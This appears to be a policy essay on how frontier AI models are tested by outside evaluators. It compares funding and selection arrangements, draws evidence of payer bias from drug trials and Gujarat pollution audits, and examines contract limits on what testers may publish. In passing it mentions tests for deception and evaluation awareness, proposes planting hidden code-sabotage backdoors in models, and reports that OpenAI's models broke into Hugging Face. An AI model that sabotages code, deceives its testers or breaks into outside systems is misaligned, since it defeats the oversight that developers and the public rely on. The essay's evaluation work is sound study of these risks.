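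Private insurers are reluctant to take on AI risk. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still had no good way to verify their customers' security.

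A law that made insurance compulsory could also give insurers the right to inspect developers, which would address part of the problem. It would have to make developers liable for the harm as well. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't work without liability, because an insurer has little reason to prevent damage its customer can't be made to pay for. Insurers would also still need someone to do the testing. Fortune (2026) published an argument that independent verification would have to develop before AI insurance could, so insurance is better suited to choosing and motivating testers than to replacing them.

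### Testing by government institutes

A government institute has no clients to lose because taxpayers fund it. It chooses its own staff and tests, and only the government can close it or replace its leaders. Its staff answer to ministers and legislators for their mistakes. The British institute found an attack that defeated GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards, which shows that a public body can do demanding technical work.

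Public institutes have difficulty competing with AI companies for specialists. Kalkar and colleagues cite salary caps, funding limits and political change as reasons it may be wise to keep even the body that licenses IVOs outside government. A public institute that relies on a developer's cooperation for access can also lose it as easily as METR can, so it may avoid antagonizing the developer even though it takes no money from the company.

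Political pressure can also replace commercial pressure. A government that wants its AI industry to beat foreign rivals may not welcome a report that delays an important model, while one that dislikes a particular company may welcome a delay to that company's model. When California's governor signed SB 813, the state's law on IVOs, its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, said that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. He was promoting his own bill, but his remark shows why it is difficult to rely on a single government's willingness to test.

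Legislators could fix some of these weaknesses. They could give an institute the same legal right of access that the FRONTIER Act would give IVOs, and charge developers fees to pay for specialists, as the FDA does with drug companies. They could also set fixed terms for the institute's leaders. Political influence is harder to remove, but having institutes in several countries test the same model could reduce it, because their governments would seldom all want the same answer.

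Public and private money can also balance each other. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Kalkar and colleagues point out that its research and review committees work independently of the funders and of each other. Neither the agency nor the carmakers can therefore easily decide what its studies conclude.

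### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester? | Who pays? | Who can dismiss the tester? | What encourages careful work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collegiate Research Council | The council | The drug company, through the council | Presumably the council | The council's scrutiny of the results |
| IVOs under the FRONTIER Act | The developer, from licensed firms | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer, while Commerce can revoke the license | The risk of losing the license |
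| Voluntary pooled fund | The fund | Developers, with some help from donors | The fund | The hope of more work from the fund |
| Compulsory pooled fund | The fund's administrator | Companies, by law | The administrator, while the licensing body can disqualify the IVO | Quality reviews that affect future work |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer | The insurer's losses if it misjudges the risk |
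| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The government | Accountability to ministers and legislators |

Of these arrangements, only the FRONTIER Act would still let the developer choose its tester. Congress could change that without creating a fund or an insurance market by having the Commerce official assign a licensed IVO to each developer for a fixed term. The developer would still pay, at a rate set in advance. There is a precedent in Britain, where the Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an independent expert to review a firm and make the firm pay.

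Such a change would remove the developer's power to reward leniency with another contract, but it would depend more on the official's judgment and political independence. It would also make a bad match between tester and model more likely, unless the official knew each IVO's strengths. The compulsory fund goes further by taking control of payment away from the developer. Researchers tried a similar combination with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, assigning them to factories at random and paying them from a central pool.

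## Whether the payer's interest shifts the findings

Proposals to stop developers from choosing their own testers assume that a company's interest in the result affects what its testers report. The best measurements of such an effect come from drug trials and an experiment on pollution auditors.

### The gap between industry-funded and other drug trials

Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, publishes the standard reference, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The 2017 version drew on 75 papers that each compared industry-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to Sismondo's *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021).

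Cochrane reported its results as risk ratios. A risk ratio of 1.27 for favorable results means they were 27% more common in industry-funded studies. If 60 of every 100 independent studies favored a product, about 76 of every 100 industry-funded studies would. The confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, and an interval that includes 1 is consistent with no difference.

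| Outcome in industry-funded studies, compared with others | Papers pooled | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on whether the product works | 25 | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) |
| Favorable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 6 | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) |

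Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate on whether products work, low on conclusions and very low on harms.

Poor methods do not explain the gap. Reviewers usually check whether a trial assigned patients at random, hid the next assignment from the staff enrolling them, tracked patients to the end and reported the outcomes it had planned to measure. Cochrane found no difference between industry-funded and other studies on any of these points. Industry-funded studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. A reader who relied only on these checks would have missed the bias.

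### How a sponsor can shape a well-run trial

Sismondo, a philosopher at Queen's University in Canada, argues that "funding is rarely just funding" because companies and their subcontractors design most industry trials, analyze the data and draft the articles. He therefore thinks the usual explanation, that independent researchers slightly favor whoever pays them, is incomplete. About 70–75% of the industry's spending on trials goes to contract research organizations (CROs) rather than independent researchers.

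This control gives a company several ways to favor its product without breaking the rules of good method:

- **Comparator and dose.** The company can test its drug against a weak rival, or against a strong rival at too low a dose.
- **Endpoint.** It can measure something that the drug is likely to improve, such as cholesterol, when patients care more about heart attacks.
- **Patients and duration.** It can enroll people who are likely to respond well, or end the trial before side effects appear.
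- **Selective reporting.** It can publish its successful trials and leave the others in a drawer.
- **Interpretation.** It can describe a mediocre result in enthusiastic terms.

According to Sismondo, Merck used most of the available design techniques across its trials of the painkiller rofecoxib. A trial that compares a drug with too low a dose of a rival can still have perfect randomization and blinding, so standard checks would not catch the problem. The lower agreement between results and conclusions in Cochrane's review also suggests some of the bias enters when people write up the findings.

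*Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined the protocols of 69 industry trials published in *The Lancet*. The sponsor appeared to have written 68 of the protocols. In 40 trials the sponsor could see the data as they came in, and in 24 of those it could stop the trial early for a broad range of reasons or for any reason. Stopping a trial when the drug happens to be ahead tends to exaggerate the drug's benefit.

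An AI developer can similarly influence which dangers a tester looks for, how long the tester has and which results appear in the system card. But a drug company has more reason to pay for careful work. It usually wants its trial to find an effect, and careless work, such as mixing up doses, tends to blur the difference between the drug and a placebo. An AI developer usually hopes that a danger test will find little, and a careless tester is likely to find less. The good ratings that industry drug trials receive for their methods are therefore weak reassurance about AI tests.

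Tests for a drug's side effects are a closer match to AI safety testing, since the sponsor hopes to find nothing. Cochrane's evidence is thinnest here, with only four papers and a confidence interval consistent with anything from a large bias to none. Lundh and colleagues do cite worrying individual cases, including antidepressant trials whose staff recorded suicidal behavior as "emotional lability" or "lack of effect," labels that would hide it from anyone reading only the final tables.

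### When different companies test the same drugs

Sismondo infers from Cochrane's figures that industry funding biases trials. But companies may instead be choosing to fund trials of better drugs, which would win more often even in fair trials.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of the same drugs under different funders. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials of it against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

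Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, Oostrom found that a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker was involved in the trial than when it was tested against the same competitors without its maker's involvement. Oostrom measured effectiveness as the drug's advantage over the placebo or the weakest drug in the trial. Companies tended to fund more effective drugs and pick weaker competitors, but the estimate excludes both effects because it compares trials of the same drugs.

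The gap was larger, at 83%, when Oostrom compared only trials paid for by different companies, which may each want a different drug to win. An earlier study of cholesterol drugs, *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, found the same pattern among industry-funded trials. The odds of a statistically significant win for the drug under test were about 20 times as high when its maker had paid for the trial. The interval ran from 4 to 93, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is very uncertain.

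Oostrom found that sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same drugs had similar doses, lengths and patients, and that these features explained only about 4% of the gap, though with a wide margin of error. Selective publication explained much more, because trials were less likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did badly.

To estimate how much this mattered, Oostrom added the unpublished trials she could find to the sample, which reduced the gap by 20%. Many others had never been found, so she repeated the calculation assuming that the trials she had, published and unpublished, were only a quarter of all those conducted. The gap then shrank by about 90%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones she found.

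Cochrane's finding that funding made no difference to selective outcome reporting is consistent with this. Reviewers assess selective outcome reporting by checking whether a published trial omits an expected result, so their assessments don't cover trials that were never published.

The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. Other rules and habits changed in the same years, so registration may not be the only cause. But if missing trials cause most of the bias, a public list of all AI tests begun, including those developers never cite, might do more good than a ban on fees.

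### Studies that found a smaller effect or none

Several comparisons do not fit the general pattern. *Impact of industry collaboration on randomised controlled trials in oncology* (2016) found similar rates of positive results in cancer trials with and without industry collaboration. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link between industry funding and the size of effects in heart-disease trials. However, 88% of those trials had industry funding, leaving too few without it for a good comparison.

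Another cancer study did find a gap between company and publicly funded trials, and missing trials cannot explain it. *Treatment Success in Cancer* included every late-stage trial of cancer treatments, published or not, that the drug company GlaxoSmithKline and a publicly funded Canadian group conducted between 1980 and 2010. The new treatment was better by a statistically significant margin in 42% of the company's trials and 25% of the public group's. The investigators judged the new treatment superior in 80% and 44% of trials, respectively. But the two organizations tested different drugs, so the company may simply have had better candidates. The investigators' judgments also depended on more than statistical significance, so enthusiasm could have influenced them.

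*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that industry-funded animal experiments reported smaller benefits from cholesterol drugs than other experiments did, yet more often reached favorable conclusions (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28). One plausible reason for the smaller estimates is that companies use animal studies to decide whether to spend far more on human trials, so an inflated result would cost them money. If so, payment does less harm when the payer needs accurate results for its own decisions. An AI developer may likewise want strict tests for internal use and gentler ones for publication.

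Researchers disagree about how readers should weigh industry funding. Sismondo's view implies that they should count it as a risk of bias in itself. *Industry funding by itself is not a reason for rating down studies* takes the opposite view, though it accepts that industry-funded studies tend to be more enthusiastic about the treatment. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, asks authors to disclose what the funder did in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. That is a sensible middle course, because a funder that only provided money had far fewer chances to shape the result.

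The payer's interest seems to shift published findings in drug research, often substantially. The effect varies by field, and much of it may come from decisions the tester doesn't make, such as which trials to publish.

### Trials run by contractors and trials run in-house

None of these studies shows whether outsourcing reduces or increases the bias. Cochrane compared industry-funded trials with other trials. It did not compare company-funded trials run by a contract research organization with those the company ran itself. That comparison matters for AI because the usual alternative to a paid outside tester is the developer's own staff, who have an even more direct stake in the company.

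No published study appears to compare how often CRO-run and in-house trials favor the sponsor. Existing comparisons measure other things. *Effect of Contract Research Organization Bureaucracy in Clinical Trial Management* (2018) compared how quickly lung cancer trials with and without a CRO started and enrolled patients. Applied Clinical Trials' *CROs Relied Upon for Larger Studies* (2013) reported a comparison of outsourced and internal trials on various performance measures, and noted that companies were more likely to outsource trials that spanned more than eight countries. A fair study of bias would have to account for such differences between outsourced and internal trials.

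The nearest evidence compares trials by who analyzed the data. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-sponsored trials. When only industry analysts had worked on the data, 92.7% of trials favored the sponsor's product, compared with 87.4% of the rest. The difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 1.8, confidence interval 0.9 to 3.9). The comparison also doesn't separate contract research organizations from sponsors.

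Even finding out who did the work can be difficult. Among the 69 *Lancet* trials, a CRO alone analyzed the data in five, the sponsor alone in 29, and the two together in six. In five others, the protocol and the published article were inconsistent about whether the sponsor or a CRO had done the analysis.

Lundh and colleagues say CROs are not independent, because the sponsor hires them and they could go out of business if they fail to satisfy its marketing department. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* points instead to CROs' safeguards and their experience, which exceeds that of many academic centers. Both may be right, since a CRO could be better than the sponsor's employees at running a trial but no freer to question its design.

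### The Gujarat pollution audits

Studies of past trials cannot fully rule out other differences between funders as the explanation, but an experiment can. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment that changed how auditors in Gujarat got their work and pay.

From 1996, Gujarat required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. The system had several protections that people now suggest for AI. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could revoke the license of any who filed false reports. No audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

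Audit prices suggested that these rules were not working. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

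- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

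Near the end of the second year, the researchers also re-measured pollution at a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for soot and other particles from boilers, but the re-measurements showed that 59% were over it. Auditors had reported 73% of the factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading satisfies the client without looking suspiciously good, but only 19% were actually in that range.

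Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the factories where the new rules applied. This is the strongest evidence that a tester's honesty can depend on the terms of the job, since the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

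The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water. The dirtiest factories accounted for the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator usually kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations, so accurate reports mainly gave the dirtiest factories a reason to cut pollution.

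### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because random assignment, central payment and re-measurement all began together for every factory in the new system. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately.

The bonus for accuracy started a year later, which provides some evidence of its effect. When it began, reported pollution at factories in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, while reports under the old system stayed flat. But the researchers did not randomize the timing, so something else might have changed too. Re-measurement may also have helped by itself, since auditors under the old system became more accurate after researchers had re-checked one of their factories.

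Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depend on each other. Without re-measurement, an auditor could take the higher fee and still make up the readings. Central payment alone would still let factories shop for a lenient auditor, and re-measurement alone would still give auditors a reason to be known as lenient. The results therefore support a fund that assigns testers, pays them and has someone repeat part of their work. They do not show that a fund would succeed without the repeat tests, or that stopping developers from choosing their testers matters more than stopping them from paying testers directly.

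The Gujarat accuracy bonus is worth copying with care. The AI Evaluator Forum opposes contingent payment, and a fee that rises when a model passes would clearly be harmful. But the Gujarat bonus depended only on whether a second measurement agreed with the first, so an auditor gained nothing by reporting a factory as clean or dirty. A rule against contingent payment for AI testers should allow this kind of bonus.

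There is little reason to expect an 80% improvement in AI testing. The Gujarat auditors often sold reports for less than the measurements would have cost, and there is no sign that leading AI testers do anything similar. A second team can also check a pollution reading with the same equipment, while many AI findings rest on judgment.

Credit ratings are closer to that kind of judgment. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. This suggests the payer can influence expert opinion as well as crude measurements.

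### AI models with several outside testers

The equivalent evidence for AI would come from paid, unpaid and government testers examining the same model. Some models have had suitable groups of testers. Nine outside organizations tested GPT-5, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has published an index of developers' safety practices.

Some of the testers covered the same subjects. SecureBio and the American and British government institutes all worked on biological risks. The two institutes and Pattern Labs tested hacking ability. METR, which accepts no fee, looked for sabotage, while Apollo looked for covert and deceptive behavior. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the British institute and Apollo both tested for misalignment, including whether the model recognized that it was being tested.

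The Institute's list covers who tested what and with what access, but it does not compare the testers' findings. It therefore cannot show whether the findings differed or whether payment caused any difference. It also does not identify which of GPT-5's private testers OpenAI paid.

The published results would also be hard to compare. OpenAI gave outsiders both early and final versions of GPT-5, so two testers could disagree because they had tested different versions. Developers also summarize outside work themselves, and OpenAI has the final say over which excerpts from a tester's report appear in its system card. A comparison based on system cards would therefore partly reflect how developers edited the findings.

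The choice of method can change results substantially even when no money is involved. METR roughly halved its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4 by changing which runs it counted as successes. If two testers had each published one of those estimates, critics might have attributed the difference to who paid them.

METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the company's early warning threshold is consistent with the idea that developers judge themselves more leniently than outsiders do. But it is one case, and it gives no evidence of what a paid tester would have concluded.

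Researchers could start with *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, which already links each evaluation to its funders, and add what each tester found, which model version it used and how much time it had. They could then compare cases where two testers asked the same question. This comparison would have the same weakness as Cochrane's review, because developers might give their easiest questions to the testers they pay.

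### The experiment that would settle it

A convincing answer requires models whose faults the researchers already know. They could take models with freely downloadable weights, train some to have a hidden problem, such as sabotaging code under certain conditions, and leave the others unchanged. The testers would not know which was which, and the researchers could count both missed problems and false alarms.

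The researchers would then randomly assign testing teams to four arrangements:

| | Developer pays | Central fund pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer chooses the next tester** | Ordinary contract work | Unpaid by the developer, but dependent on it for future access |
| **Fund chooses the next tester** | Assigned tester, with a fee from the developer | Close to the Gujarat system |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of choice, and comparing the columns would show the effect of payment. The Gujarat experiment could not separate these two effects. A fifth group, made up of the developer's own staff, would allow a comparison between contractors and in-house teams, which drug research lacks. All teams would need the same access, time and computing budget. They would register their methods in advance, and every report would become public.

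The study could measure pressure on the testers only if the developer cared about the outcome. The developer could agree to delay its product launch if the testers found a serious problem, and to actually use the study to award later contracts. A separate panel would grade the raw transcripts without knowing who had paid or chosen the team. If the panel saw a danger in transcripts that the team had called harmless, the team would have misjudged what it found. If the transcripts contained no trace of a planted danger, the team would not have looked hard enough.

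The number of tests needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose teams under one arrangement wrongly clear 29% of dangerous models and teams under another wrongly clear 5%, roughly the change in false readings in Gujarat. About 35 verdicts per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. For a gap like Cochrane's, with favorable verdicts rising from 60% to 76%, each group would need about 130. Verdicts from the same team tend to resemble each other, so the numbers actually needed would be higher, and a study that used only the handful of leading models released each year would be far too small.

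## Who controls what testers may publish

In drug research, much of the bias toward sponsors may come from unpublished trials. The contract between a company and its researchers often specifies who decides whether to publish a result. These contracts are usually private, but many trial protocols describe the publication terms, and the ethics committees that must approve a trial before it enrolls patients keep copies of the protocols.

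### Publication terms in drug trials

Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, examined 647 protocols for randomized trials with industry involvement. Six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved the protocols between 2000 and 2003. An agreement about publishing the results was mentioned in 456 of them. In 393 of those 456 (86%), the company could reject a manuscript or at least review it first. Only 39 left the researchers free to publish, and the other 24 referred to separate documents that the team could not obtain.

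The 86% figure combines two very different powers, the right to veto publication and the right to review and comment. Kasenda and colleagues originally sorted these separately, but the protocols were often too ambiguous to tell them apart. They cite a smaller Danish study of 88 protocols, which found that the company could have prevented publication in half of the trials.

Researchers were much freer to publish when they were the sponsors and a company only contributed drugs, money or practical help. Of those 39 agreements, 25 placed no limits on publication, compared with 14 of the 417 in which a company was the sponsor.

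Medical journal articles usually left out these agreements. Kasenda and colleagues found articles for 268 trials whose publication terms they knew, and in 197 of them (74%) the authors did not mention the agreement. In 25 articles the authors implied they had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those trials contained restrictions.

In a later study, *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) used freedom of information requests to obtain documents for 42 trials that Danish committees had approved in late 2012 and early 2013. Companies fully sponsored 32 of the trials. Of those, 29 had explicit limits on publication, and the terms of the other three were unclear. Only one of the ten partly sponsored trials had explicit limits.

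| Limit on publication | Trials with this limit (of 42) |
|---|---|
| The company can review drafts | 30 |
| Researchers must wait for a set period | 22 |
| The company can delay publication | 21 |
| Researchers must comply with the company's comments | 13 |

None of the consent forms in the 30 restricted trials told patients about the limits on publication. Many people join trials partly to help future patients, and they might have wanted to know that a company could hold back the results. Paludan-Müller and colleagues faced a similar restriction, because they had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents and so could not publish detailed examples.

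A company can also influence an article without a publication clause, by having its employees help write it. Lundh and colleagues found that the sponsor could influence publication in 64 of the 69 *Lancet* trials they examined. In 56 of these it had a co-author on the paper, in three the manuscript needed its approval, and in five it had a right to review or comment.

They also examined 12 company-funded trials that academics appeared to have run independently. Eight showed signs of the company's influence, such as a confidentiality clause or a right to stop the trial early. In four, the published article said the sponsor had no role in the writing, although the protocol gave it one.

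The three studies show what companies were allowed to do, but not how often they did it. Most of the trials are also more than a decade old. Still, a veto can affect a report even if the company never uses it, because the researchers know the company will read their draft.

### Delay without falsification

Suppose a doctor finds that a drug works no better than a placebo, and the contract gives the company 60 days to review the draft. On day 59 the company asks for another analysis. The company owns the data, as sponsors did in at least 19 of the 32 fully sponsored Danish trials, so the doctor has to ask the company for the figures. The company then gets another 60 days to review the revised draft. After that, it asks the doctor to wait until it has filed a patent application.

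In this invented case, the doctor has other work to do and may eventually give up on the paper, even though nobody has changed a number and every request has an innocent explanation. The company may be right that the paper needed another analysis.

Delaying publication does more damage in AI because companies replace their models quickly. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and its evaluation of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 15 weeks later. If OpenAI had delayed the GPT-5 report by four months, it would have come out after the newer model.

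A developer can also mislead readers by delaying only the unfavorable reports. Suppose ten testers each submit an accurate report, seven favorable and three unfavorable. The developer approves the favorable ones within a week but spends four months querying the others. On the day of release, the public sees only the seven favorable reports.

### JAMA's rule on independent analysis

*JAMA*, a leading American medical journal, tried to limit sponsors' control by requiring academic authors to independently analyze the data from industry-sponsored trials. The rule was still in force in 2012, when Lundh and colleagues urged other journals to consider adopting it.

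Academic authors had analyzed the data on their own in only two of the 69 *Lancet* trials, and the companies had paid them in both.

After *JAMA* introduced the rule, it published fewer industry trials. Companies may have sent their papers to less demanding journals or found independent analysis too slow or expensive. Lundh and colleagues expected other journals to be reluctant to adopt the rule, because journals earn money by selling companies reprints of their trials.

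An AI tester that demanded full freedom to publish could lose work in the same way if its competitors accepted stricter terms. Testers therefore have a good reason to agree on minimum terms together, as they have begun to do with AEF-1.

### OpenAI's contracts with testers

OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers in November 2025. In some of them, the tester is called a "Supplier." The tester must keep confidential its own "Work Product," the terms of the agreement and what it learns about OpenAI.

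The tester may still use its work for research or teaching if the use is noncommercial and discloses no confidential information without advance written permission. OpenAI must also review any publication and approve it in writing.

Some of a tester's work stays confidential even after OpenAI releases the model. Under the agreement, work a tester produces with an unreleased model is confidential, and "unreleased" covers every version and snapshot that OpenAI has not made public. Testers often work with such versions. If a tester found that an early snapshot deceived its users, and OpenAI then released a later snapshot, the finding would still be confidential.

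OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. But the approval clause, as published, does not limit OpenAI to those reasons or set a deadline for its reply. Unless another part of the contract does, OpenAI could block a report by not replying.

Another excerpt, apparently from a different type of agreement, is less strict. The duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers may publish noncommercial work without approval if the results come from a publicly available version of the technology. Two years is still a long time in this field, since METR's evaluations of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol appeared less than 11 months apart.

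The approval requirement also applies to testers who take no fee. METR (2026) began its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's "comms and legal team required review and approval of this post." Lawyers can check a report for trade secrets, but communications staff protect the company's reputation, so they are a poor choice to approve a safety report. METR does not suggest in its note that the review changed its findings, and telling readers about the review was better than the silence Kasenda and colleagues found in most journal articles.

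OpenAI has let testers publish reports after it reviewed them. It lists examples by METR and the security firm Irregular on GPT-5, and by Apollo Research on an earlier model, o1. OpenAI has therefore not used its approval right to block all outside work, but these examples can't show whether it blocked or softened other reports.

### How other developers' terms compare

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the terms that eight developers offered outside testers. Much of its information came from the developers' own answers to a survey.

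| Developer and model | What outside testers could publish |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Their own reports, after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Reports on pre-release tests with approval; independent tests of the released model without it |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No right to publish listed; the company wrote up the results itself |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Their own reports, after company review and possible redaction |
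| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Their own reports without approval, once the model was public |

The comparison gave no terms for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI named its testers. Google DeepMind's own staff also rated the severity of the testers' findings, and a reader who doubted the company's summary would not have known whom to ask.

Testers' freedom to test released OpenAI models is valuable, but it does not let them reproduce every finding. For example, if a model's private reasoning shows that it recognized a test, a tester who later has only the public version, without that reasoning, may be unable to demonstrate the problem again.

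### The terms of OpenAI's embedded pilots

Apollo Research negotiated more specific protections for its four-month pilot inside OpenAI. It will publish one report on whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control. A second report will cover safety evaluations, the company's internal use of models, and whether anyone could detect such behavior. Apollo can list the questions it could not assess.

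Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them an essential part of the agreement.

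This is a clear improvement on the 2025 excerpts, which state no such limit on OpenAI's reasons for refusing approval. But most of the damaging evidence inside a company is also confidential. If an internal record shows that staff ignored a warning, OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove it as confidential without mentioning that it is embarrassing. Apollo could still publish its conclusion and say that the evidence is missing, but readers would have to decide how far to trust Apollo.

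In its six-week pilot, Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. OpenAI can also ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information from the rest of its report.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most worrying term in the two pilots, because it applies even to results that contain no secrets. Developers brought evaluators inside largely because dangerous behavior can occur before release, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. If Transluce found similar behavior in an internal-only model, it could not publish the result.

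Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can therefore act on a danger that the public never hears about. This helps protect against executives ignoring a bad report, but it does not let outsiders check whether the committee acted.

### What employees may tell a tester

Apollo can publish information it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

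Requiring a second source is reasonable because an engineer may misremember an event or repeat a rumor about another team, and a published report could make the mistake look like an established fact. It is also normal practice in journalism.

Journalists do not usually need the subject of a story to be one of the sources, but Apollo sometimes needs OpenAI to confirm a claim before publishing it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers dismissed a safety concern in a meeting. If nobody wrote this down and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo cannot publish the claim. It can say that OpenAI refused an attestation, but readers may not learn what OpenAI refused to confirm.

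OpenAI also limits Apollo's access to employees. According to NPR, OpenAI has approved certain employees in advance, and Apollo must inform the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its evaluators. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The rule protects secrets that an employee might reveal by accident, but it also prevents employees from taking complaints about the company to Apollo privately.

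Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots." Many problems never appear in the documents an evaluator thinks to request, so employees may be the only ones who can point them out.

In October 2026, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had dismissed researchers accused of sharing information with METR. There is a reasonable case for dismissing staff who share secrets without permission. A company would hesitate to let evaluators in if it could not control what information they received, and an employee may not know which details would help a competitor or an attacker.

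The case against dismissing researchers for sharing information is that it may frighten other employees into silence, including those who only want to report a safety problem through approved channels. The strength of the arguments for and against dismissal depends on what the researchers shared and whether they had a safe way to raise it inside the company. If employees had a protected channel for taking safety concerns to evaluators, companies could more easily punish real leaks without discouraging warnings.

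### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

A tester can learn a lot that it is unable to publish, as METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

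METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure close to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Readers can see one important part of the evidence, which comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many tests. METR estimated that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

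These figures leave plenty of room for judgment, so the evidence Anthropic redacted matters more. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could also share its main conclusions about risk freely.

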